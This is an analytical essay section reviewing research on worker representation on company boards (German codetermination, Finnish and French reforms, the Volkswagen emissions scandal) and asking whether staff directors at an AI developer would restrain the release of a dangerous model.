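These figures probably overstate what staff could do. The researcher Raabe interviewed 89 supervisory board members at Germany's largest listed companies in 2005 and 2006. According to Sadowski, Raabe found that the shareholders' directors usually meet before a session to agree on a common position, and so do the employees' directors. If the shareholders' directors have already agreed, they won't have the divisions that give staff their power in the index.

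In May 2024, labour representatives held half the seats on the board of the German industrial group Thyssenkrupp. They voted against selling a fifth of its steel business to the Czech billionaire Daniel Kretinsky, but the chair's vote counted twice, and the board approved the sale (Steitz and Burger, 2024, *Thyssenkrupp board approves partial sale of steel unit to billionaire Kretinsky*). Staff do better when some of the shareholders agree with them. At Volkswagen in 2026, the unions and the state of Lower Saxony, a large shareholder, both opposed management's overhaul plan (Reuters, 2026, *Can Volkswagen sidestep board opposition to push through its overhaul?*).

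### Bargaining and delay

Open defeats like this are unusual. Most of Raabe's interviewees described boards that try hard to reach consensus, and said the casting vote comes up mainly during major restructurings. The bargaining takes place before the meeting, usually through the chair, who is often the only shareholder representative in direct contact with the staff side. In the meeting, the vice-chair may be the only one to speak for the staff. Counting votes would therefore miss much of what staff directors achieve. For example, executives who expected the staff side to object to a release might add a month of testing before putting the release on the agenda.

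Consensus can also mean that staff directors have given up. The French worker director quoted earlier had never overturned a vote since first being elected in 1999. A Finnish representative said management had already decided what to do by the time the matter came up, leaving only details to negotiate. The number of seats may explain part of the difference. At the largest German companies, the chair must use an extra vote against half the board to overrule the staff side, which is embarrassing enough to be worth avoiding. A majority of five to two can overrule its staff directors without an extra vote or the embarrassment of using one.

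Overruling staff directors can still damage a company's relations with its workforce. After the Thyssenkrupp vote, Tekin Nasikkol, a labour leader at the steel business, said the chair had "buried the last hopes" of fair cooperation, according to Eurometal's *Thyssenkrupp approves sale of tk Steel stake*. An AI developer might worry more than a steelmaker about offending its staff, because its best researchers can easily find work at a competitor. But the threat of departures is credible only if many colleagues agree with the staff directors. Sadowski cites research finding that German worker directors reject management's proposals only when they are sure of support on the shop floor. If most employees at an AI developer wanted the new model released, the staff directors would probably not oppose it.

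Staff directors might also trade their consent for other benefits. Sadowski notes that executives can win over the staff side with concessions on matters where it has no legal say. At an AI developer, the concession might be more time for testing, but it might also be a larger bonus pool, and that would not help the hospitals.

German law lets staff directors delay one kind of decision, the appointment of top executives. On a board of twelve, a candidate first needs eight votes, so the six shareholder directors must persuade two from the staff side. If they fail, a committee with two members from each side has a month to propose a candidate. The board then votes again, and seven votes are enough. If nobody gets seven, the board votes a third time, and the chair has an extra vote. The shareholder side can always win in the end, but without any staff votes it needs three ballots and several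 weeks.

In practice, disputes seldom go that far. Raabe found that when the staff side resists a candidate, the candidate usually withdraws or the shareholder side drops them. Thyssenkrupp was again an exception. Its board extended the chief executive's contract to 2031 although Jürgen Kerner, the board's deputy chair and a senior union official, had said he would vote against it. The company would not tell Steitz and Käckenhoff whether the chair had needed the casting vote.

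The same steps apply to dismissing an executive. Staff who liked a reckless chief executive could hold up a dismissal for weeks, just as cautious staff could hold up an appointment.

American law has no similar rule for model releases, but a company could write one into its charter. For example, if the staff directors objected to a release, the board might have to wait a month before voting again. In the hospital case, this would give the testers a third of the time they wanted. The delay would give executives in a hurry a reason to offer a compromise, but also a reason to keep such decisions away from the board.

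### Decisions that never reach the board

Executives may not find it difficult to keep a decision from the board. German supervisory boards must meet at least four times a year and usually meet no more often, while an AI developer can release several models between quarterly meetings. A German board can require executives to get its approval for certain transactions. Without a similar rule on releases, the chief executive in the hospital example could launch the model, and the staff directors might hear about it afterwards.

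A board could also use a committee that excludes staff directors, as Dammann warned. Strine and colleagues argue that worker directors need places on the important committees, naming those for pay, personnel and nominations. That list is sensible for protecting workers, but the committee that reviews safety would matter more for protecting the public from a dangerous model.

Staff directors also depend on management for their jobs. The German act forbids companies to penalise them for their board work, whether in pay or in career. Removing one early takes a three-quarters vote of the employees or their delegates. But an employee loses the seat when the job ends, so a dismissal that survived a court challenge would also remove the director from the board. American companies can usually dismiss employees without giving a reason, so staff directors there would need similar protection in the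 law or the company's charter. Even with it, a researcher who lost a promotion or access to computing power after opposing a release would find it hard to prove that the two were connected.

In one survey that Sadowski cites, 97 percent of German worker directors also sat on a works council, which gives them another source of information and colleagues to consult. The staff side of a twelve-member board also includes two union representatives, who can come from outside the company. An AI developer with two staff seats could copy this mix by reserving one seat for an employee who works on the models and the other for an outsider whom the chief executive cannot fire.

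## How worker directors affect investment and financial risk

In 1979, three years after Germany gave workers half the board seats at its largest firms, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that codetermination would deprive firms of capital. Workers would begin "eating it up", they wrote of the firm, by turning its assets into consumption or personal property. Investors would then refuse to supply more money, leaving the country with less capital, more unemployment and lower incomes.

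If staff directors made it harder for an AI developer to raise money for computing power, they would slow the developer down whether or not a particular model was dangerous. People who want AI to advance more slowly might still welcome this.

### Why workers might scare off investors

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, set out the reasoning behind this prediction, which economists call hold-up. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a machine that will earn $120 million after ordinary wages. Once the company has installed the machine, it could resell it for only $50 million. Running the machine is now worth $70 million more than selling it, and the workers can demand part of that difference as higher pay. If they get a fraction φ of it, the owners receive, in millions of dollars,

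120 − 70φ.

The owners recover their $100 million only if φ is at most 2/7, or about 29 percent. If they expect the workers to take half, they won't buy the machine, even though it would earn $20 million more than it costs.

Training an AI model may be even more exposed to this problem, because a company cannot resell computing time it has already used. If the half-finished model were worth nothing to anyone else, the owners in the example would receive 120 − 120φ and would lose money if the workers took more than a sixth.

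Board seats would make hold-up worse if they gave workers more power in pay negotiations. Firms with worker directors should then pay higher wages, invest less, or both. A simple comparison of German firms with and without worker directors cannot test this, because those with them are usually larger, and large firms differ in many other ways.

### The German reform of 1994

The 1994 reform offers a better comparison. The governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats wanted to abolish the one-third rule for all stock corporations with up to 500 employees. The Social Democrats, who controlled the upper chamber, wanted to keep it. In late May the parties agreed to keep the rule for existing companies and drop it for new ones, and parliament passed the law within weeks.

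Small companies that registered after the 10 August cutoff could not have worker directors, and older ones could not escape the rule by re-registering as new stock corporations. The compromise came so late that founders had little chance to delay registration, and Jäger and colleagues found no sign that they did.

The researchers compared 229 stock corporations registered within two years before or after the cutoff. They confirmed that the law had changed who sat on boards. Among small listed corporations, workers held 29 percent of the seats at those registered before the cutoff and about 3 percent at those registered after it.

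Older companies might also differ from younger ones simply because of their age. To allow for this, the researchers added 12,639 limited liability companies, whose rules the reform did not change, and calculated

effect = (old stock corporations − young stock corporations) − (old limited companies − young limited companies).

If age alone raised wages, it should raise them among the limited companies too, and the subtraction would remove it.

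Neither method showed a detectable effect on wages. The most precise estimates put the effect on the firm's pay premium (how much more it pays than other firms would pay the same workers) at 0.4 to 2.3 percent, and the simpler comparisons rule out an effect above about 4 percent. Worker directors also did not help employees gain more from the firm's success. With or without them, a firm with 10 percent higher output per worker paid about 0.7 percent more.

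The table shows how precise the main results are. It compares older and younger stock corporations in the same industry and year, and gives the paper's logarithmic differences as percentages.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of worker directors | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pay premium | +0.4% | −3% to +4% |
| Value added per worker | +2% | −18% to +28% |
| Number of employees | +0.5% | −26% to +37% |
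| Fixed assets | +73% | −13% to +244% |
| Fixed assets per worker | +80% | +5% to +207% |

Summaries of the research differ widely on how worker directors affect fixed assets, which are long-lived property such as buildings, equipment and patents. A non-technical summary of *Labor in the Boardroom* on the National Bureau of Economic Research website reports "40 to 50 percent larger" capital stocks. In an earlier version of the paper, Jäger and colleagues wrote without qualification that giving workers control rights raises capital formation. In their 2026 overview, Jäger and Schoefer describe capital intensity as "if anything, slightly higher".

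The later version of the paper gives four main estimates of the increase in fixed assets per worker, ranging from 0.44 to 0.59 log points, or about 56 to 80 percent. Two are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the other two only at the 10 percent level. None of the four estimates for total fixed assets is distinguishable from zero. With just over 200 stock corporations, the data can rule out a large fall in capital per worker but cannot show how much it rose, if it rose at all. The results suggest that investment stayed the same or increased, which contradicts Jensen and Meckling.

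Worker directors may favour investment because they expect to stay with the company longer than many shareholders do. Berthold Huber, a worker representative on the board of Siemens, told a newspaper in 2004 that codetermination served to secure the company's future through investment and innovation. Alternatively, managers and workers may both prefer a bigger company and spend money on growth that shareholders would rather receive as dividends. Jäger and colleagues found no effect on profits, but they lacked the dividend data needed to test this explanation.

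The German results should reassure investors more than people who want AI development to slow down, because neither explanation gives reason to expect staff directors to restrain an AI developer. Much of such a company's investment goes into chips and data centres, and staff directors with the same preferences as their German counterparts would probably vote for more of both.

The companies in the 1994 study were also small. The typical stock corporation had about 65 employees, and fewer than 7 percent of the younger ones ever reached 500. Giving workers a third of the board seats may have a smaller effect, or a different one, at a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing.

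### Finland, France and comparisons between countries

In 1991, Finland gave workers at firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Jarkko Harju, working with Jäger and Schoefer, compared firms that had between 150 and 250 employees in 1988 with firms that had between 50 and 149. Because the groups were based on 1988 headcounts, a firm could not change groups by shrinking after the law passed. After the reform, pay relative to other firms fell in both groups, but less in the larger firms. By 1997, the larger firms had a pay premium of about 2 percent, while the smaller firms had none.

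Productivity, investment and survival also tended to improve in the Finnish firms that the law covered, most clearly productivity. But Finnish firms and workers negotiate the form of representation, and they have mostly chosen information sharing over strong voting rights. Jäger and Schoefer suspect that this design explains the gains. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a staff director who brings test results to the board but can rarely stop a release.

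France brought worker directors into its large companies in 2015. Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke studied the results in *A Seat at the Table* (2025) and, according to Jäger and Schoefer, reached conclusions similar to those for Germany and Finland. French companies have much more hostile relations with their workers than German or Finnish ones do, so the French result makes it less likely that worker directors are harmless only where companies and workers already cooperate. This matters for the United States, where employers often fight unions.

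Comparisons of whole countries are less precise. In *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) examined ten major reforms among 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. They compared each reforming country with a weighted average of other countries, chosen to resemble it before its law changed. They found no significant effect on the growth of wages, productivity or national income per person, or on labour's share of income. The margins of error are too wide to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, so the study mainly adds to the evidence against Jensen and Meckling's prediction of collapse.

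### Why the effects are small

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer suggest three reasons why codetermination has changed so little. One is that the laws give workers little authority, since shareholders can nearly always outvote them. A minority may still get its way on matters the majority cares little about, but these don't include wages or the release of a major model, on which the company's revenue may depend. This explanation would therefore apply to the American proposals too.

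Another reason is that many European workers already have an informal say in how their workplace runs, so a formal right adds little. The same is probably true of senior researchers at AI developers, though informal influence over daily work does not guarantee that bad test results reach the board.

The third explanation is that industry-wide bargaining and strong labour laws may already solve the problems that worker directors would otherwise address. American workers mostly lack both, so worker directors could have a larger effect in the United States than in Germany. But the effect could be smaller if, as Strine and colleagues argue, board seats work only when unions and works councils support them. No American company has provided a good test of either possibility.

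### Insurance against layoffs

Effects that are small on average can be larger in a crisis. *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (Kim, Maug and Schneider, 2018) examines what happens when an industry shrinks. It starts from the idea that workers may accept lower pay in return for a promise that the company will keep them on in bad times. Such a promise is hard to enforce, because a company that has paid lower wages for years can still save money by firing people when sales fall. Worker directors could make the promise more credible, since they would be on the board when it decided on layoffs.

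The researchers matched 142 large listed German companies to records of employment and pay at their individual workplaces from 1990 to 2008. They counted an industry as in a slump when employment at other companies in it fell by at least 5 percent and did not recover the next year. They compared companies where workers held half the board seats with companies where workers held a third or none.

During slumps, companies where workers held half the board seats kept about 8 percent more of their staff than other companies. White-collar and skilled manual workers were fully protected, as far as the researchers could tell. In return, workers with vocational or higher qualifications earned about 3.3 percent less at these companies. The 1994 study found no wage reduction, but it examined much smaller firms and compared those where workers held a third of the seats with those where they held none.

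Because the parity rule covers only larger companies, the protection might have come from their size rather than from their boards. Kim and colleagues tested this by trying other thresholds between 1,500 and 2,500 employees. The effect was strongest around 2,000, the actual threshold. They also compared companies just below and just above 2,000 employees and again found more protection above it, but this result disappeared when they narrowed the comparison to very few companies. These tests make it reasonable to think that board parity caused the protection.

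Unskilled manual workers at the same companies got no protection. Kim and colleagues found no unskilled manual workers among the labour representatives on the boards. This suggests that worker directors protect the groups they come from and may do little even for other employees of the same company. At an AI developer, staff directors elected by engineers might shield engineers from layoffs while the cuts fall on the contractors who label data.

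Job protection could still help safety indirectly. A developer short of money might be tempted to dismiss the people who test its models, because they bring in no revenue. German experience suggests that staff directors would resist, at least if the testers had a vote. Parity firms also hired more slowly when their industry was growing. Their workplaces expanded roughly half as much as those of other companies, which grew by about 4 percent. This might restrain an AI developer's growth a little, though it could spend the money saved on hiring on computing power instead.

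### Why protecting jobs can make a company fragile

A company that cannot cut its wage bill has higher operating leverage, which means that its profits change more when its sales change. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year and spends $60 million on wages and $30 million on other costs, leaving a profit of $10 million. Then its sales fall by a fifth. If it can cut all its costs by a fifth too, it still makes $8 million:

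80 − 48 − 24 = 8.

If it cuts the other costs but keeps the whole workforce on full pay, it loses $4 million:

80 − 60 − 24 = −4.

The lower wages that Kim and colleagues found would reduce the loss in the bad year but not eliminate it. If pay were 3.3 percent lower throughout, the wage bill would be $58 million, and the company would make $12 million in a normal year and lose $2 million in the bad one.

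*Board-Level Employee Representation and Risk Sharing Between Shareholders and Employees* (Udoieva-Wagner and Rapp, 2025) uses the introduction of the 1976 parity law as a natural experiment, which supports a causal reading of its results. After the law, labour costs became less responsive to revenue, especially in industries where workers change jobs often, and operating leverage rose. Kim and colleagues likewise found that profits and market value fell more in slumps at companies with parity. They found no significant difference in performance across good and bad years combined, however, so lower wages seem to roughly compensate shareholders for the lost flexibility.

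High operating leverage is a problem for a company that may need to delay its product. In the hospital example, the company earns nothing from the model during the three months the testers want, but it must still pay its staff and probably its suppliers of computing power. If the staff directors have ruled out layoffs, the company can cut its spending less while it waits, so a long delay hurts its finances more. Protecting jobs could therefore add to the pressure to release the model.

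### Borrowing

Lin, Schmid and Xuan (2016), in *Employee Representation and Financial Leverage*, found that worker directors were associated with more borrowing, even though debt gives workers more reason to fear bankruptcy. They measured leverage as debt divided by debt plus the book value of shareholders' equity. Among 103 German firms with 1,500 to 2,500 domestic employees, leverage was about 10 percentage points higher just above the 2,000-employee threshold than just below it.

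A second test used the introduction of the 1976 law and covered 203 listed firms from 1972 to 1983. Firms that had to adopt parity raised their leverage by about 5 percentage points compared with firms of similar size that did not have to. Both methods aim to isolate the law's effect, and their results suggest that it increased debt.

Lin and colleagues think the reason is that workers and banks want similar things. However well a risky project turns out, a bank receives only interest and repayments, and a worker receives mostly wages. Both lose if the project bankrupts the company. A bank may therefore lend more, and on better terms, to a company whose worker directors watch the managers. In a sample of 253 loans to 61 firms, companies with parity paid about 1.5 percentage points less in interest, had longer to repay and accepted fewer restrictive conditions. The loan evidence is closer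 to a correlation, because the loans went to firms of all sizes instead of only those near the threshold.

The researchers also found that the effect on debt disappeared at firms where a bank owned shares and so had its own influence. In 2000 a tax reform gave German banks a reason to sell such shares, and many did. Among the affected firms, only those without parity then reduced their debt. This fits the idea that worker directors had been doing some of the banks' monitoring for them.

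Companies with parity took fewer risks in other ways. They made fewer acquisitions, and the stock market reacted better to those they did make. Their cash flows and profits varied less from year to year, and their share prices moved less for reasons specific to the company. This is compatible with the finding that their profits fall further in slumps, because avoiding risky takeovers steadies profits in ordinary years, but a fixed wage bill reduces profits more when sales fall sharply.

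Debt makes losses larger. If the company in the earlier example also owed $5 million a year in interest, its loss in the bad year would grow from $2 million to $7 million. A board can therefore choose safer projects and still leave the company less able to absorb losses. The evidence does not show that this makes German firms fail more often. In the 1994 study, about half the stock corporations still existed after 20 years, with no lasting difference between those with worker directors and those without. But those firms were small, and their workers held only a third of the board seats.

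Comparisons around the 2,000 threshold also have a weakness that has grown over time. Bigus, Grahn and Kieslich, in *Codetermination and CEO compensation*, report that some German companies avoid parity by adopting the European Union's company form before they reach the threshold. Nine of the 66 companies in their sample that should have had parity gave workers less than half the seats. If the companies that avoid parity are those that expect the most trouble from worker directors, comparing the rest will make worker directors look less harmful than they are. The study of the 1976 law does not have this problem because the European company form did not exist then, so its estimate of about 5 percentage points is probably the more reliable of the two.

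### Pensions and executive pay

Heusel, in *Employee Representation and the Risk of Corporate Pension Plans*, found that German firms with parity fund their pension plans more safely and invest the plans' money more cautiously. Like the borrowing study, this one relies on differences that the law created, so it is stronger evidence than a plain correlation. But workers lose their own retirement income if the plan fails, so the finding is weak evidence of how they treat risks to other people.

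Executive pay might be a better sign of a board's attitude to risk, because stock options reward risk-taking. Suppose a chief executive has an option to buy a share for $100. A safe plan would leave the share price at $100, making the option worthless. A risky plan with an even chance of raising the price to $150 or cutting it to $50 would produce the same average price, but the executive would gain either $50 or nothing, an average of $25. The executive would therefore prefer the risky plan, but workers might lose their jobs if the price fell, so worker directors have a reason to oppose options.

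Bigus and colleagues looked for this in the pay of chief executives at 111 listed German companies from 2015 to 2022. They scored each company on the workers' share of seats on the board and on the committee that sets pay, and on whether a worker representative was deputy chair. They found no significant link between this score and stock options. Some of their other measures were associated with fewer options, but the link disappeared when they allowed for observations of the same company in different years not being independent. Only about 11 percent of the companies granted options, which makes any effect hard to detect.

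Companies with stronger codetermination were more likely to defer part of the chief executive's bonus, so that it depended on results over several years. This finding held up better, but it is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not prove causality. The deferral was also modest, typically three years, and most of the plans relied mainly on the share price. A chief executive paid this way has a reason to avoid a scandal within three years, but little reason to worry about harm that appears later or never affects the share price.

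### Jobs and dangerous products

Together, the German studies suggest that worker directors tend to protect skilled jobs and favour the company's long-term survival. Such directors would support caution about a dangerous product whenever it threatened the company. If the hospital-hacking model were likely to bring lawsuits that could bankrupt the developer, a staff director who cared only about colleagues' jobs would want it fixed before release.

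The same director might vote the other way when the delay threatened jobs more than the release did. Let *p* be the probability that the model causes serious harm, and *q* the probability that such harm leads to layoffs at the developer, for example because the victims can trace it and sue. Let *d* be the probability that waiting leads to layoffs, perhaps because a competitor wins the customers. A director concerned only with jobs would prefer to wait if

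*pq* > *d*.

Suppose *p* is 10 percent, *q* is 20 percent and *d* is 5 percent. Releasing the model then has a 2 percent chance of putting jobs at risk, and waiting has a 5 percent chance. The director would vote for release despite a 10 percent chance of serious harm to hospitals.

The number of patients harmed affects this calculation only indirectly, if greater harm is easier to trace or leads to larger claims, and only until the claims are large enough to bankrupt the company. A developer worth $10 billion would fail whether it owed $10 billion in damages or $1 trillion, and its employees would lose the same jobs. Concern for the company's survival therefore gives the least guidance on the largest disasters, which are what many supporters of staff directors worry about most.

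AI researchers may also care less about their employer's survival than German industrial workers do. Bigus and colleagues attribute workers' caution partly to skills that are useful only at their present company and lose their value if it fails. An engineer who knows how to train large models can take most of that knowledge to a competitor. Many AI staff have shares or options to lose, but these can also make them more willing to take risks.

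The financial studies also do not measure risk to outsiders. They measure swings in profits, share prices and employment, which would reflect damage to a hospital only if it eventually cost the company money. Research on pollution, tax and fraud is more relevant to outsiders. Staff directors at an AI developer might well care about patients for moral reasons, and some might care more than the investors' directors. But this would depend on whom the staff elected, because the interest in job security that best explains the German results would not in itself give directors a reason to protect patients.

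## Whether worker directors protect people outside the company

A company can treat its employees well while harming outsiders. In *Employee Participation in Corporate Governance and Corporate Social Responsibility*, Gelter (2016) distinguishes internal from external responsibility. Internal responsibility covers people in a long-term relationship with the company, mainly its employees. External responsibility covers everyone else its decisions affect, such as people who breathe its fumes. Gelter, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks codetermination clearly improves how companies treat their staff, but sees no general reason for it to improve how they treat outsiders.

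Research on working conditions supports the claim about staff. Jirjahn, Mohrenweiser and Smith, in *Works Councils and Workplace Health Promotion in Germany*, found that workplaces with a works council were more likely to go beyond what the law requires for their employees' health. There is less evidence about people outside the company, and it is more mixed.

### When staff gain from harming others

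If a factory saves money by polluting, its owners make more profit, and its workers may get bigger bonuses, better careers and more secure jobs. Gelter therefore expects staff and shareholders to agree often about how to treat outsiders. Both would also lose if the pollution ruined the company's reputation.

How far staff gain depends on who suffers the damage. Let *G* be the company's gain from a harmful practice and *H* the total damage it does. Suppose staff receive a fraction *g* of the gain and suffer a fraction *h* of the damage. Staff who think only of themselves will favour the practice if

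*gG* > *hH*,

even when the damage is much larger than the gain.

Suppose the factory saves €10 million by not fitting filters, and its smoke does €30 million of damage to people's health. Staff receive a fifth of the saving, or €2 million. If the smoke settles near the factory, so that workers and their families suffer 30 percent of the damage, they lose €9 million and should want the filters. If a tall chimney spreads the same smoke across Europe and they suffer 0.1 percent of the damage, they lose €30,000 and are better off without filters.

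People do not vote only for their own benefit. Gelter concedes that employees' values may be closer to society's than are the values of directors who represent profit-seeking investors. CUSP's *Democratising Firms* goes further and argues that environmental rules work poorly partly because the outside pressure on companies has no internal counterpart, which democratic control of firms would supply. Whether staff act on such values against their own interests is an empirical question.

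### Pollution near the workplace

The best evidence that staff care about harm that also affects them comes from works councils. For *Works Councils and Environmental Investment*, Askildsen, Jirjahn and Smith (2002) used interviews with managers at 985 manufacturing plants in the German state of Lower Saxony about investments made from 1993 to 1996. They expected councils to help with local pollution in particular, because clean air around a plant benefits every worker there. No single worker has much reason to bargain for it, but a council can bargain for all of them and could accept slightly lower pay or harder work in return.

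The table gives the estimated percentage-point difference in the probability that a plant made each kind of investment, after adjusting for size, industry and other characteristics. About one in six councils dealt with environmental questions, and the last column compares plants that had one of these councils with all other plants.

| Investment | Any works council | Council active on the environment |
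|---|---|---|
| Any measure to reduce pollution | +8.0 | +12.7 |
| Cleaner production process | +8.7 | +7.4 |
| Filters and similar equipment | +7.8 | +18.4 |
| Waste management and recycling | +10.4 | +18.1 |
| Environmental training for staff | +7.0 | +12.3 |
| Environmentally friendly products | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Green products help people elsewhere, while most of the other measures help people in or near the plant. Plants with a larger share of manual workers, who probably breathe more of the fumes, were also more likely to invest in most of the local measures and less likely to introduce green products. This is what one would expect if staff pushed hardest against pollution that reached them.

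The contrast between local and distant harm is less certain than it looks in the table. The statistical model's coefficient for green products is about 0.15, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.44. That range includes zero, but also the 0.23 that the researchers found for pollution measures in general. The results are correlations, so plants with councils may differ from the rest in ways the survey did not measure. The managers also reported only whether they had invested, not how much pollution fell.

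Managers' attitudes also mattered. Councils were clearly associated with local investment where managers thought that involving workers in decisions was good for motivation. Where managers disagreed, Askildsen and colleagues found no significant benefit, although fewer than a tenth of their observations fell into this group. An AI developer whose executives resented their staff directors might benefit little from them, even on risks shared by everyone who worked there.

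### Targets, bonuses and ratings

Research on boards mostly measures what companies promise or how agencies rate them. Scholz and Vitols (2019), in *Board-level codetermination*, scored German companies on how strongly workers were represented on the supervisory board. Companies with higher scores were more likely to adopt "substantive" policies, such as targets for cutting pollution, but no more likely to adopt "symbolic" ones, such as joining the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme that asks for few specific commitments.

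*Mitbestimmung fördert CSR* (Böckler Impuls, 2019) reports that the link remained in a sample of 96 companies between 2006 and 2014 after the researchers controlled for revenue, profitability, ownership and industry. The researchers attributed the link to the interests of employees, who benefit from job security and a cleaner workplace but gain little from polishing the company's image. That explanation gives no reason to expect the same effort for people outside the company.

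Some of the policies counted as substantive are also fairly weak. They include publishing a separate social responsibility report, which about 72 percent of the companies did, and guaranteeing jobs, which mainly helps staff. A pollution target is more demanding, but a company can set one and miss it. The foundation that funded the study, which has close ties to German unions, has also reported that companies with strong codetermination are almost twice as likely as those with none to mention sustainability in their governance guidelines (Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2020)). Such a mention is even weaker evidence of reduced harm than the policies are.

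French research gives better evidence of cause and effect. Laws of 2013 and 2015 required large companies to add employee directors, and the requirement reached companies at different times. *Board-level employee representation and corporate sustainability* (Cavaco, Crifo and Reberioux, 2025) therefore compares changes at companies that had just gained such directors with changes at those that had not. It found that employee directors made companies more likely to tie executives' pay to social and environmental goals, especially when those directors sat on the committee that sets pay. It also found that tying pay to these goals improved companies' social and environmental performance.

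BMW has tied part of its management board's pay to cutting carbon dioxide emissions. An AI developer might similarly withhold bonuses from executives who release a model before fixing the faults its testers found. Staff directors on the pay committee could press for this without having to win a vote on any particular release.

Such bonuses do not work everywhere. Cavaco, Crifo and Guidoux (2022), in *The integration of CSR criteria into executive compensation*, followed nearly 4,000 listed companies in richer countries from 2004 to 2018, by which time about a fifth had adopted the bonuses. Where employees and other groups already had a role in governance, social and environmental ratings improved and financial performance did not change significantly. At companies run mainly for shareholders, the ratings did not improve significantly and financial performance fell. An American developer that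 copied the bonus without changing anything else might therefore gain little.

These ratings come from the agency Vigeo Eiris, which scored companies from 0 to 100 on their policies and actions in five areas, including how they managed their own staff. A higher score can reflect less harm to outsiders, better career programmes or a more thorough written policy.

Another French study suggests the opposite about the environment. *The ESG-financial performance relationship* (Nekhili, Boukadhaba and Nagati, 2021) compared companies that had employee directors with similar companies that did not, using 2007 to 2017 data from the SBF 120, an index of large French shares. Directors elected as labour representatives were associated with better social scores but worse environmental and corporate governance scores. The pattern was reversed for directors who represented employees as shareholders. Lee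 and colleagues also link broad employee share ownership to better environmental performance at listed American companies.

Both French findings could be true. If labour directors improve the treatment of staff enough, a company's overall rating can rise while its environmental score falls. Cavaco, Crifo and Reberioux have the stronger design because a law, not the companies themselves, determined which companies got employee directors. Matching can adjust only for differences researchers can observe. But Nekhili and colleagues separate conduct towards staff from conduct towards the environment, the distinction that matters most here. Their result is what we would expect from Gelter's argument if environmental spending competed with spending on employees.

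### Measured impact

*Employee Voice and Corporate Governance* (Bartosch, Nicklich and Jackson, *ILR Review*, January 2026) comes closer to measuring harm. It examines the environmental impact of German companies and concludes that a strong employee voice in corporate governance is a key factor in reducing it. This is the most encouraging result for people who want staff directors to protect outsiders, because cutting carbon emissions mostly helps people outside the company and can put jobs at risk.

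Their method, fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome. Researchers score each company from 0 to 1 on how fully it has a condition, such as strong employee voice, and on how fully it shows the outcome, such as low environmental impact. If company *i* scores *x* on the condition and *y* on the outcome, the consistency of the pattern is

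Σ min(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) / Σ *xᵢ*.

Suppose three companies score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 for employee voice, and 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4 for low impact. Adding the lower of each company's two scores gives 1.5, and adding the voice scores gives 1.6. Consistency is the first total divided by the second, or about 0.94. A consistency near 1 means that companies with strong voice nearly always have low impact.

The method suits a question in which several conditions work together, but it does not estimate how much an extra staff director would reduce emissions. It also cannot rule out that cleaner companies have stronger worker representation for some other reason. Bartosch and colleagues also conducted interviews, which help with this problem. The interviews show labour representatives using different strategies to turn their legal rights into influence over environmental questions. Those rights were written for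 other purposes, so how representatives used them depended partly on what they chose to care about.

Staff and public interests would diverge more clearly over tax avoidance than over pollution, because staff bear hardly any of the loss. If a company with 10,000 employees avoids €80 million in tax in a country of 80 million people, each resident loses about €1 in public services. If a tenth of the saving goes to staff, each employee gains €800. A worker director who voted against the scheme might be acting for the public, but might also fear a penalty large enough to threaten jobs. If companies with worker directors were found to avoid less tax, that would therefore be at least as much evidence of aversion to legal risk as of concern for taxpayers.

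### Volkswagen

Volkswagen gave its staff more power than almost any other large company did, but it still cheated on pollution tests. From 2007 to 2015 it fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official test and cut emissions while the test lasted. On the road, the cars could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. American regulators made the deception public in September 2015.

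Employee representatives hold half of the 20 seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board. Seven of them work for the company and three come from unions, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. Lower Saxony, which owns part of the company and wants to keep jobs in the state, appoints two more directors. Building or relocating a plant requires a two-thirds majority, so the employee representatives can block either on their own. According to Gelter, labour and its political allies arguably had a majority on the board at the time of the emissions scandal.

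Elson, Ferrere and Goossen (2015) argue in *The Bug At Volkswagen* that this structure helped to cause the scandal. One reason they give, in a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, is that employees on a board help to supervise themselves, which may make the board less alert to misconduct. They add that shareholders' representatives in German companies often respond to codetermination by doing business informally, sending out papers late and holding fewer meetings, so the whole board knows less and supervises less well.

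Their more persuasive point is that everyone with power at Volkswagen wanted the company to grow. The Porsche and Piëch families controlled just over half of the shareholder votes, and Ferdinand Piëch, a former chief executive who chaired the board, wanted to build the world's largest carmaker. Growth also meant more jobs, which suited both the employees and the state government. So nobody with enough votes to object had a strong reason to ask how the company was meeting its targets.

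The alliance continued even without Piëch. In the spring of 2015 he tried to remove the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but the works council and the premier of Lower Saxony backed Winterkorn, and Piëch had to resign instead. The council's chair said of Winterkorn, "Together with him we have written an unprecedented success story." A few months later the scandal broke, and Winterkorn resigned too.

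*Worker Participation, Sustainability and the Puzzle of the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal* (2019) instead attributes the scandal to dictatorial leaders, labour leaders who were too friendly with them, and an ordinary hierarchy below the board in which workers did as they were told. On this account, the remedy would be to give workers more power at every level, so that those who noticed wrongdoing could challenge it.

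In both explanations, labour leaders were too close to management. The explanations differ on whether worker power caused this or whether workers had too little power where it was needed. Gelter's evidence fits the second view slightly better. He writes that a fairly large number of employees must have known about the software, but that the board appears not to have known. If so, the engineers' knowledge did not reach the board even though seven of their colleagues sat on it. An outside research team exposed the cheating. More power for junior engineers might have helped, but only if they had wanted to use it, and they too benefited from selling the cars.

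Gelter argues that staff, like shareholders, did well while the cheating worked and badly once it failed. He does not think that codetermination weakened the board's oversight. In his view, how a company treats outsiders depends less on who elects its directors than on how effectively it makes people comply with the law.

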